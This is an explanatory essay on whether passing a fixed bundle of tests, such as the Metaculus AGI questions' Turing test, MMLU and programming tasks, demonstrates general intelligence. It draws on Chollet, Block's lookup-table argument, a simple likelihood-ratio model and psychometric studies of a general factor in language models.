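# Whether passing a bundle of narrow tests shows general intelligence

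## Background: a list of tests in place of a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do, unlike a system built for one job such as playing chess. The term has no agreed definition, partly because people disagree about what "intelligence" means. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a 1986 exercise in which two dozen prominent psychologists tried to define intelligence and all gave somewhat different answers.

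Forecasters who try to predict when AGI will arrive often replace the idea with a list of things that one machine has to do, such as pass an exam, finish a video game, and put together a model car. Replacing a vague concept with conditions that people can observe and check is called operationalization. A set of tests that together serve as one criterion for general intelligence is called a bundle. Using a bundle makes the question answerable, but it is harder to determine whether the answer is still about general intelligence.

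### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question concerns a future event and comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine its answer. Metaculus, an online platform that hosts two much-quoted questions about AGI, takes predictions from anyone and combines them into one community forecast. It also scores participants on their accuracy over time (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 2023), which gives them a reason to keep updating their predictions.

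Vague criteria cause problems when a forecast is scored. Someone has to rule on what happened before a forecast of "2030" can be marked right or wrong, and that person may be a moderator who has never spoken to the question's author and is reading the criteria ten years later. The author, forecasters and moderator may all have different ideas of what AGI is. The criteria should be clear enough that people who disagree about the concept can still reach the same verdict from the same evidence.

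Most public talk about AGI would not meet that requirement. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, which leaves no standard for checking their claims.

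Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* has the same gap, although it otherwise takes scoring seriously. Each edition makes predictions for the coming year and marks the previous year's. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), reports that Benaich gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses in the 2026 edition, on the principle that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, not just the easiest. The last of the nine new predictions, "AGI 2027", has no definition and so no conditions to score it against.

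One alternative to defining general intelligence is to let experts decide when it has been reached. The creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, tried this by having the market pay out if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One would-be bettor refused to take part because they thought industry experts were biased, and asked for a definition instead. Another commenter gave a reason for betting "no": the Metaculus question behind the market included a particular Atari game and required one unified system to do everything. A list of tests is attractive because a person with no settled view on machine intelligence can still have a well-informed view on whether a program will get through an Atari game.

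### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the older of the two questions on Metaculus in January 2020. It has four conditions, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize (a prize for text-only conversation);
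- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of human test takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

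The harder question followed in August 2020, under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Here the standard is that at least some humans can do each task, which is a good deal more demanding than what a typical graduate finds easy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question for bettors on that site, has these conditions:

- The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
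- Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It must score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and average at least 90% across them.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with only its first attempt at each problem counting.

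The MMLU condition has changed. The copy of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March 2026 includes the 90% average but not the 75% floor. Under the floor, a system that guessed blindly on three of the 57 subjects and got about a quarter of those answers right would have failed. Under the average alone, it could still pass by averaging just under 94% on the other subjects.

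Both questions also require a single "unified" system. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car. A collection of separate specialist programs could not do this.

The general question resolves when a system demonstrates all four abilities. A confident, credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions is also enough, as is a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. Metaculus administrators also judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The question therefore still relies on some expert opinion, which the list was supposed to replace, but much less than a market that resolves on whether "experts agree". The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described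 the winning system and its abilities, even if the verdict comes later.

In late October 2026, the community median on Metaculus for the weakly general question was 3 September 2027. The quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, so the combined forecast put a quarter of its probability before the first date and a quarter after the second. For the general question, the median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had forecast on each question.

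These numbers change a lot. In June 2026 the medians on Metaculus were still June 2028 and February 2033, so the general question's date came forward by more than two years in about four months. That partly reversed an earlier shift, when the general question's median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 by late October of that year. Some of the movement must reflect news about AI. Some may reflect the wording, since forecasters who answered with and without the MMLU floor were, strictly speaking, predicting different events. Some people also probably answer based on the headline without reading the four conditions.

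### Three meanings of generality

Whether passing either list of tests would show general intelligence depends on what "general" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

The plainest sense of "generality" is breadth of performance. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some 70 definitions of intelligence in one sentence, quoted by Chollet, which says that intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this reading, a system is more general the more kinds of task it does well and the less those tasks resemble each other. Chollet notes that nobody has specified the range beforehand, so a truly general system must also cope with tasks it has not met. "Generality" without a qualifier means competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks not named in advance. A bundle of tests fits this definition poorly, because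 its author has named every task in advance and published the list.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks. Skill at a task, he argues, depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge by hand, can produce any level of skill at a chosen task, so the score is little guide to how the system would do on other tasks. He judges a system by how much skill it acquires from a given amount of knowledge and experience, and by how different the new tasks are from what it already knew.

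Chollet uses chess as an example. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

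If Chollet is right, a test score means little without a record of how the system was prepared for the test, and the Metaculus criteria mostly leave that out. Only the weakly general question limits preparation, by restricting the SAT exams in the training data and the hours of play in Montezuma's Revenge. The general question has harder tasks but no such limits, so it is more lenient about preparation. Even a high score on a direct test of learning does not establish general intelligence. Chollet's paper introduced ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, to test learning directly. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark's latest successor, ARC-AGI-3, warns against reading even a near-perfect score on that version as proof of AGI.

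General intelligence also has a statistical meaning, which is a common factor behind many scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the single dimension that accounts for most of this shared variation the general factor, or *g*. If something similar held for machines, a few well-chosen tests could stand in for many that nobody ran. This meaning would most help someone proposing a bundle of tests, but it is also the one that a single pass can do least to establish, because a common factor is a pattern across many test takers and no correlation can be computed from one machine's four scores.

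The three do not always occur together. A developer could train a system heavily on ten thousand separate tasks and produce one that is very broad but still very bad at learning a new task. A system that learns quickly but has had little training might know almost nothing and fail most exams. And the scores of a hundred AI models could share a common factor merely because the larger models had more training data on every subject. A model's score on one test would then help predict its scores on the others, even if none of the models were good at learning.

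### False passes and false misses

A system can pass every test in a bundle without having broad competence (a false pass), or have broad competence and still fail the bundle (a false miss). For example, a machine that could do the work of a law firm and an engineering department but kept getting stuck in the last rooms of Montezuma's Revenge would be a false miss on the weakly general question.

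Both terms make sense only if there is a standard for AGI outside the list. If the four conditions were the definition of AGI, any system that met them would be AGI, and a false pass would be impossible. When a system meets the written conditions, the moderator is right to resolve the question as passed, however limited the system turns out to be. In a false pass, the reader makes the mistake by concluding from the result that AGI has arrived.

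Forecasters have worried about false passes almost from the start. A commenter on *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that the criteria only required one system to solve four tasks that were already almost solved, which would fall well short of automating all human work. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, resolves when the general question does, according to whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still count, which is essentially Chollet's objection. In April 2026 the market's probability that the question is too weak was 76%. That figure is weak evidence about the bundle, because very few people had traded in the market and the outcome rests on one person's opinion. But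 it does show that someone can expect a system to meet the criteria without expecting to be impressed by it.

If a false pass is likely, a system will probably pass the tests before AGI exists, so the Metaculus median of November 2030 is too early as a forecast of AGI. If a false miss is likely, the median is too late. The median forecasts when a system will pass tests involving a conversation, a model car, an exam and some programming problems. Using it to forecast general intelligence also requires an estimate of how often each kind of error would occur, which the median doesn't include.

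## Deciding what a pass is meant to show

Someone who proposes a bundle can claim three different things about a system that passes it. The strongest claim is that general intelligence means passing the tests. A more modest claim is that a pass is sufficient for general intelligence, so no system without it could pass every test, though a system with it might fail for some unrelated reason. The weakest claim is that a pass is evidence, which means only that it makes general intelligence more likely.

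Different cases count against each claim. A general system that failed the tests would refute the definition but not sufficiency. A single narrow system (one without broad competence) that passed would refute sufficiency but not the evidential claim, because good evidence can occasionally mislead. Metaculus can resolve its questions without choosing among the three claims, but a reader has to choose one before drawing a conclusion about AGI.

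### Passing as a definition

The best-developed case for treating tests as a definition comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) started from the proposal that being intelligent means excelling at all established, validated intelligence tests. They thought IQ tests alone were too narrow, so they widened the proposal to tests of every mental ability, including creativity and mechanical skill, and lowered the standard from excellence to "at least solid performance". They called the attempt to build agents that meet this standard Psychometric AI, and argued that this is what the field of AI is, or ought to be.

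That list is much longer than four tests. It includes the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in which an examiner might ask why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic, and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people list unusual uses for tin cans. Bringsjord and Schimanski, like forecasters, favoured tests because a test has a clear start and end and gives a verdict that can stop an unproductive argument.

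Their own robot, PERI, can solve the part of the Wechsler scale in which people arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. It records the colours and shapes on each block, divides the target pattern into pieces, searches for blocks that match them, and puts the blocks in place with a mechanical gripper. It solved a harder commercial puzzle in seconds, where a clever person might need half an hour. This method works only on block puzzles and is no help with the question about tyres. An engineer could in principle satisfy the definition this way, with a separate method for each test. But Bringsjord and Schimanski told critics that their goal was a robot that could pass tests it had never seen, and no list of existing tests includes that requirement.

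Ned Block pointed out another problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981): defining anything by a test makes the test infallible. We can sensibly ask whether a system that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason, such as a jammed gripper, but defining intelligence by the test would make both questions absurd. Bringsjord and Schimanski ended up asking the first. If a future PERI excelled at every established test, would we call it a genius, or decide that human intelligence goes beyond what tests can measure? They said they did not know, but they would have had much less to wonder about if intelligence meant only excelling at the tests.

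The two Metaculus bundles are even less suited to being definitions. They contain different tests, and if the harder bundle defined general intelligence, dropping its 75% floor for MMLU subjects would have changed what general intelligence is. It makes more sense to say that this changed how general intelligence is tested.

The Turing tests in both bundles derive from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. Turing avoided the problem by declining to define thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which he said that, if he had to define it, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that doing well in the game was sufficient but not necessary for thinking.

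### Passing as a guarantee

Block attacked that weaker claim too, by describing a machine that passes a Turing test without any intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many sentences in that time and English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers works through these conversations and keeps every one in which one side always answers sensibly. The team might keep the answers consistent by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

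The machine stores all these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The judge gets a sensible answer to everything, but the machine only looks things up. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He argued that the same method would work for a robot. If its senses register a limited amount of detail, it can receive only a finite number of inputs in a given time, and the programmers could prepare a response to each, which would let it handle the model car as well as the conversation.

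Some philosophers reject the comparison with a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the machine does process information, which might be enough for some level of intelligence. This dispute matters less if generality means broad competence, because a robot with a sensible response ready for every possible situation would be competent at everything, even if its internal processing didn't count as intelligent. A much smaller machine, whose lookup table covers only the tests in the bundle, is more worrying because it would pass them and be useless at any other task.

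Whether such a machine could exist depends on the test, and for open conversation it almost certainly could not. Block quoted an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumed for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott later calculated that the table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, a figure cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Block answered the objection about size by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

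Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted that reply but argued that it makes no practical difference. A pass cannot logically prove that a machine is doing more than reciting from memory. But given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, he argued, it can prove this statistically, with a chance of error too small to matter. He noted that this defeats only Block's argument, and that another argument against the Turing test might still succeed. The encyclopedia similarly points out that ruling out giant tables does not rule out every other way of imitating intelligence.

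Shieber's defence works because a judge can say anything, so it doesn't apply to other parts of the Metaculus bundle. The MMLU questions are fixed, and anyone can download the answers. A student could build a small version of Block's machine in an afternoon by making a table that matches each question to the correct letter. The table would fit easily on a phone and score 100% in all 57 subjects.

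Adding more tests does not make a pass guarantee general intelligence either. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that a suite of tasks presented as a model of generality "in fact defines a specific task", namely getting the highest score on that suite. Forty tests would be a bigger task than four, but still a specific one. Barack and Jaegle say the same of IQ tests and the SAT, because researchers may find that scores correlate with performance elsewhere, but the connection is never a necessary one.

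Barack and Jaegle reach this view from a more radical one, that intelligence belongs only to an agent together with its surroundings. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way around Manhattan much better with his notebook. They conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. A reader can reject that conclusion and still accept the point about task suites, which requires only that doing one set of things never logically implies doing another.

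*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a system's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from Q, a probability distribution over all the tasks that matter. If f(t) is the system's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, then its generality is E[f(t)]. A benchmark measures f(t) only for the tasks in some fixed set S. If the tasks in S have a total probability of one in a million under Q, then perfect scores on all of them guarantee only that the system's generality is at least one in a million.

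They illustrate this with engineers who build robots for ball games. One assumes that only handball and badminton will matter and tunes a robot for those two. The robot excels at both but fails at polo. The failure is stipulated, since this is a thought experiment, but a buyer could not have predicted it from the robot's handball and badminton scores. The problem is harder for AGI because nobody has agreed on what belongs in Q.

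### Passing as evidence

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks the problem goes beyond whether the tests are sufficient. A system with general intelligence would answer correctly, but inferring general intelligence from correct answers is the logical mistake of affirming the consequent, because many other things could have produced those answers. A student who passes an exam, for example, may know the subject or only the answer key.

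Roitblat applies this even to ARC, the puzzle benchmark that Chollet designed to test learning directly. A developer could generate a huge number of similar puzzles, pay people to label the rule behind each one, and have a model report the labels. The people would have done the reasoning, but the score would look the same as if the model had done it. Roitblat concludes that no set of benchmarks can demonstrate generality, and that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a correct answer.

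The objection works against treating a pass as proof, but "no value" goes too far. An empty cookie jar does not prove that a particular child took the cookies, but it is fairly good evidence if that child was alone in the house all afternoon. People often infer causes from effects, and they do it well when they have some idea of how likely the other explanations are. Roitblat shows that other explanations for a pass exist, but to show that a pass has no value as evidence, he would have to show that narrow systems are as likely to pass as general ones.

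The same reasoning explains why some passes should count for more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Turing's test was always about probability. One short conversation with an inexperienced judge should raise our confidence in a machine a little, and later sessions could easily reverse that. Success in many long sessions, against skilled judges and with different human participants, should raise it a lot, because a machine is very unlikely to get lucky that many times.

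Some researchers already argue for AGI on evidential grounds. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they use a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence rather than one definitive test. It runs from adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, to revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. They do not claim a proof, so it would be unfair to object merely that a narrow system might conceivably do all this. A useful objection would be that a narrow system is quite likely to do it, which is a question of probability.

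### How strong the evidence is

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. Here it is the probability that a general system would pass divided by the probability that a narrow one would. A ratio of 1 means the pass is worthless as evidence, and a ratio of 100 means it is very strong evidence that the system is general.

A simple model shows what the ratio depends on. Suppose that every system is either general or narrow, and that it has to pass all *n* tests in the bundle. The model needs three more quantities:

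- *a* is the chance that a general system passes any one test.
- *b* is the chance that an ordinary narrow system passes any one test.
- *q* is the chance that a narrow system was trained for the whole bundle, and so passes each test as often as a general system does.

Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that once we know which kind of system we have, its result on one test tells us nothing more about its result on another. A general system then passes everything with probability *a*ⁿ, and an ordinary narrow system with probability *b*ⁿ. For narrow systems as a whole, we have to average over those that were trained for the bundle and those that were not, which gives *qa*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)*b*ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the last:

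*a*ⁿ / [*qa*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)*b*ⁿ]

Dividing the top and bottom by *a*ⁿ makes it simpler:

1 / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(*b*/*a*)ⁿ]

Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, so the inputs here are illustrative. Let *a* be 0.9, *b* be 0.3 and *n* be 4. Suppose we thought, before seeing any results, there was a 10% chance the system was general.

If nobody trains for the bundle, *q* is 0. A general system passes all four tests with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A narrow system has a 30% chance of passing each test, so it passes all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The ratio is 3⁴, or 81. To update the probability that a system is general, we convert it to odds and multiply by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 81 gives 81 to 9, or 9 to 1, so passing all four tests raises the probability to 90%.

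Now suppose that *q* is 0.2, so one narrow system in five was trained for the bundle. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general, and about 66 of those pass. Of the 900 narrow systems, 180 were trained for the bundle, and about 118 of them pass. Only about 6 of the other 720 do. That makes 190 passes, 66 of them by general systems, so the probability that a system which passed is general is only 35%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 81 to 4.8.

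Adding more tests barely helps. With eight tests, an untrained narrow system has almost no chance of passing, but untrained systems already caused few of the false passes. Trained systems cause nearly all of them, and in this model they do as well on the extra tests as general systems do. The ratio therefore rises only to 5.0, and it can never exceed 1/*q*, which is 5 here, however many tests we add. Meanwhile, a general system's chance of passing all the tests falls from 66% to 43%, because each extra test is another chance to fail. This drop comes from requiring a pass on every test, and other passing rules would change it.

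| Chance that a narrow system was trained for the bundle (*q*) | Tests (*n*) | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of generality after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 66% | 0.8% | 81 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 66% | 7.3% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 66% | 13.8% | 4.8 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 43% | 8.6% | 5.0 | 36% |

Halving *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 has a far larger effect than doubling the number of tests. A reader judging a reported pass therefore learns more from how the developers prepared the system than from the number of tests.

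Some of the model's assumptions make a pass look like stronger evidence than it would be in practice. Real tests are not independent, since a narrow system that does well on one written exam will probably do well on the next. In the extreme case, where every system passes either all the tests or none, four tests provide no more evidence than one. The ratio is then 0.9/0.3, or 3, even if nobody trains for the bundle, and the probability after a pass is 25%.

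The model may also understate how often trained narrow systems pass. It sets their pass rate equal to that of general systems, but a developer who aims at a published list might achieve a higher one. If trained systems always passed, with *q* still at 0.2, the ratio would be 3.2 for four tests and 2.2 for eight. A longer list would then make a pass weaker evidence, because general systems would sometimes fail the extra tests while trained ones never would.

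The starting probability matters too. With a ratio of 4.8, someone who began at 50% should end up at 83%, while someone who began at 1% should end up at about 5%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The resolution criteria cannot settle a disagreement that comes from different starting probabilities.

An unannounced test would help much more than a longer list of published ones. Suppose a system has passed the four published tests, with *q* at 0.2, and then faces one surprise test that training on the bundle doesn't help with. A general system passes it with probability 0.9, and any narrow system, trained or not, with probability 0.3. If the system passes, its odds of being general triple, and the probability rises from 35% to 61%, whereas four more published tests raised it only to 36%.

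## Choosing the tests: why batteries work for people and whether they work for machines

Employers and schools judge people on a few hours of testing, and the results predict a good deal about how those people will do later. A bundle of four tests for machines is meant to work similarly, by standing in for everything a general system ought to be able to do. Psychologists call a set of tests given together a battery. Batteries work for people because of a pattern in human scores and because examiners can take many human abilities for granted, but neither may be true of machines.

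### Why a few tests are enough for people

The idea of a general factor goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

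Spearman attributed the pattern to *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × *g* + *eᵢ*

where λ*ᵢ* is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on *g*) and *eᵢ* covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If *g* and all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and *g* accounts for λ² of the variance in each test. Loadings of 0.7 would therefore give correlations of 0.49, with *g* accounting for 49% of the variance. Real figures are close to this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual share as 40 to 60%.

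A person's scores on a few tests can help predict their score on one they have not taken. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the average score on *n* of them accounts for *nr*²/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) of the variance in scores on the next test. With *r* at 0.5, one test accounts for 25%, four for 40%, and an unlimited number for 50%. Four tests therefore account for four-fifths of the maximum. The other half of the variance comes from whatever is specific to the new test, so adding more tests of this kind cannot predict it.

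The choice of tests also matters surprisingly little. Krakauer cites research in which the general factors from separately constructed batteries correlated above 0.95 with each other, and other work linking *g* to education, job performance and health.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying capacity, a sort of mental energy. Later researchers proposed the speed of neural processing or a particular brain network.

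Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such capacity is necessary. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 processes of equal importance and each test uses a random 500, two tests will share about 250, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which matches the human figure without any general ability.

According to mutualism, a more recent theory, abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, reads more, and learns more about other subjects. In both Thomson's theory and mutualism, *g* is a statistical summary of the scores, not a thing in the head that causes them.

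The disagreement matters more for machines than for people, because in people the correlations hold whatever causes them. If Thomson was right, an engineer could build the processes that four tests happen to sample and leave out the rest. If mutualism is right, the correlations come from childhood development, which the machine didn't go through.

Test batteries for people also depend on abilities that nobody tests. Someone who sits the SAT can almost certainly recognise a friend's face, remember yesterday and learn a new route home. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them. A machine may lack some of them even if it scores well on the SAT. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists continual learning over long periods among the things current AI systems cannot do, and suggests that the lack of good tests for it may be one reason.

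### The common factor in machines

Researchers have looked for a positive manifold in machines by treating AI models as the test takers. Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They used 12 tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, both higher than in people.

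Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions, which makes the scores so reliable that random error barely weakens the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar. None tested spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the 57-subject exam in Metaculus's general question.

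Three of those nine were made up of MMLU subjects, one from law and ethics, one from health, and one from a miscellaneous group that included marketing and computer security. These three correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, so across these models the knowledge subjects behaved almost like one test. That is a concern for anyone who counts MMLU as 57 tests of breadth. The mathematics tests were more distinct, so a bundle that already has a law exam would gain more from a mathematics exam than from a medical one.

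Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, since so many of them measure the same thing. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides performance into a larger set of skills and separates, for example, long-document comprehension from general language understanding.

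Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He took 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU, school word problems, competition mathematics, programming, and graduate-level science. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and dropped the graduate-level science benchmark. A single dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

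Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while every lab was following the same recipe and fell when they began to specialise. That may be right, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four test takers can differ along three dimensions at most, so even random scores would put at least a third of the variance on the largest one. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to remove any real relationship between the benchmarks, one dimension still accounted for at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce that figure more often. The decline on all five benchmarks, from 92% to 77%, is better evidence because it compares two groups of seven models, though both groups are still small.

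He also removed the general factor and found that the benchmarks then mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, such as knowledge against programming, but most of the negative correlation is a result of arithmetic. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A high score on one must be offset by lower scores on the others, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

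### Why scores can rise together without a general ability

If we gave tests of arithmetic and drawing to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Release date has a similar effect on AI models' scores. Krakauer found that it accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on the school word problems and 72% on graduate-level science. Those figures alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two benchmarks, even if they had nothing else in common. But after he removed the release-date trend, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and one dimension still accounted for 77% of the variance.

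Model size is another common cause of correlated scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after allowing for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size, and proposes a statistical model that includes size. In that model, no single factor dominates. The two largest account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third for 14%.

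This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kearns's model also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because scores level off near zero and near 100%. When Kearns used the S-shape but left size out, the factors came out practically the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, and it leaves a good deal of correlation unexplained.

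Developers also train their models on much the same internet text. A lab that collects a cleaner copy of the web will improve its model's performance in both law and medicine. Labs also know which benchmarks their competitors report and work on all of them, so a well-funded lab tends to score well across the list. This is Chollet's objection about tasks known in advance, applied to a whole population of models.

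Correlations between test scores can still be useful even if model size drives all of them. A high score on four tests would still predict a high score on a fifth, as long as developers keep building models in the same way. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who summarised each of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks in three numbers, then used those numbers to predict performance on more complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks.

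Predictions like that are least reliable for the system a forecaster cares about most, the first to pass a demanding bundle. That system will probably be at the frontier, and its developers may have used a method that none of the earlier models used. Psychologists can apply old correlations to new people because human development changes little from year to year, but an AI lab can change its methods in a month. The correlations for AI models also cover only tasks that many models have attempted, and these studies include nothing like assembling a model car.

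### How many tests would cover every task

In *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, Chojecki (2025) makes a mathematical case for batteries that does not depend on correlations between models. He argues that the choice of tests matters little if evaluators use enough of them. He compares this to students who train for a mathematics olympiad on past problems until they have learned the logic behind them and can solve new ones.

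Chojecki treats every possible battery as a point in a space where similar batteries are close together. He assumes that performance varies smoothly, which means that a system's score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. Suppose that every possible battery lies within a distance δ of one the evaluators have used. If the system reaches some threshold on all the ones they used, then its score on any battery at all is at least

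threshold − 2*L*δ

Packing the tests more densely makes δ smaller and the guarantee stronger. Nothing needs to be known about how the system works.

The difficulty is the number of tests required. Chojecki does not calculate it, but a simplified example gives a rough estimate. Suppose that tasks differ along *d* dimensions, such as duration, background knowledge needed and dependence on vision, each running from 0 to 1. Let the distance between two tasks be their largest difference on any one dimension, and let *L* be 1. A system scores 0.9 on every test, and we want to be certain that it would score at least 0.7 on every other task.

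We can then lose up to 0.2, so we set 2δ = 0.2, which gives δ = 0.1. Each test covers the tasks within 0.1 on either side, a stretch of 0.2, so five tests cover one dimension. Two dimensions need a 5 × 5 grid, and *d* dimensions need 5*ᵈ* tests.

| Dimensions along which tasks differ | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

The factor of 2 in Chojecki's formula is conservative, since smoothness between neighbouring tasks would by itself contribute only *L*δ. Without the factor, three tests per dimension would be enough, but ten dimensions would still need 59,049 tests.

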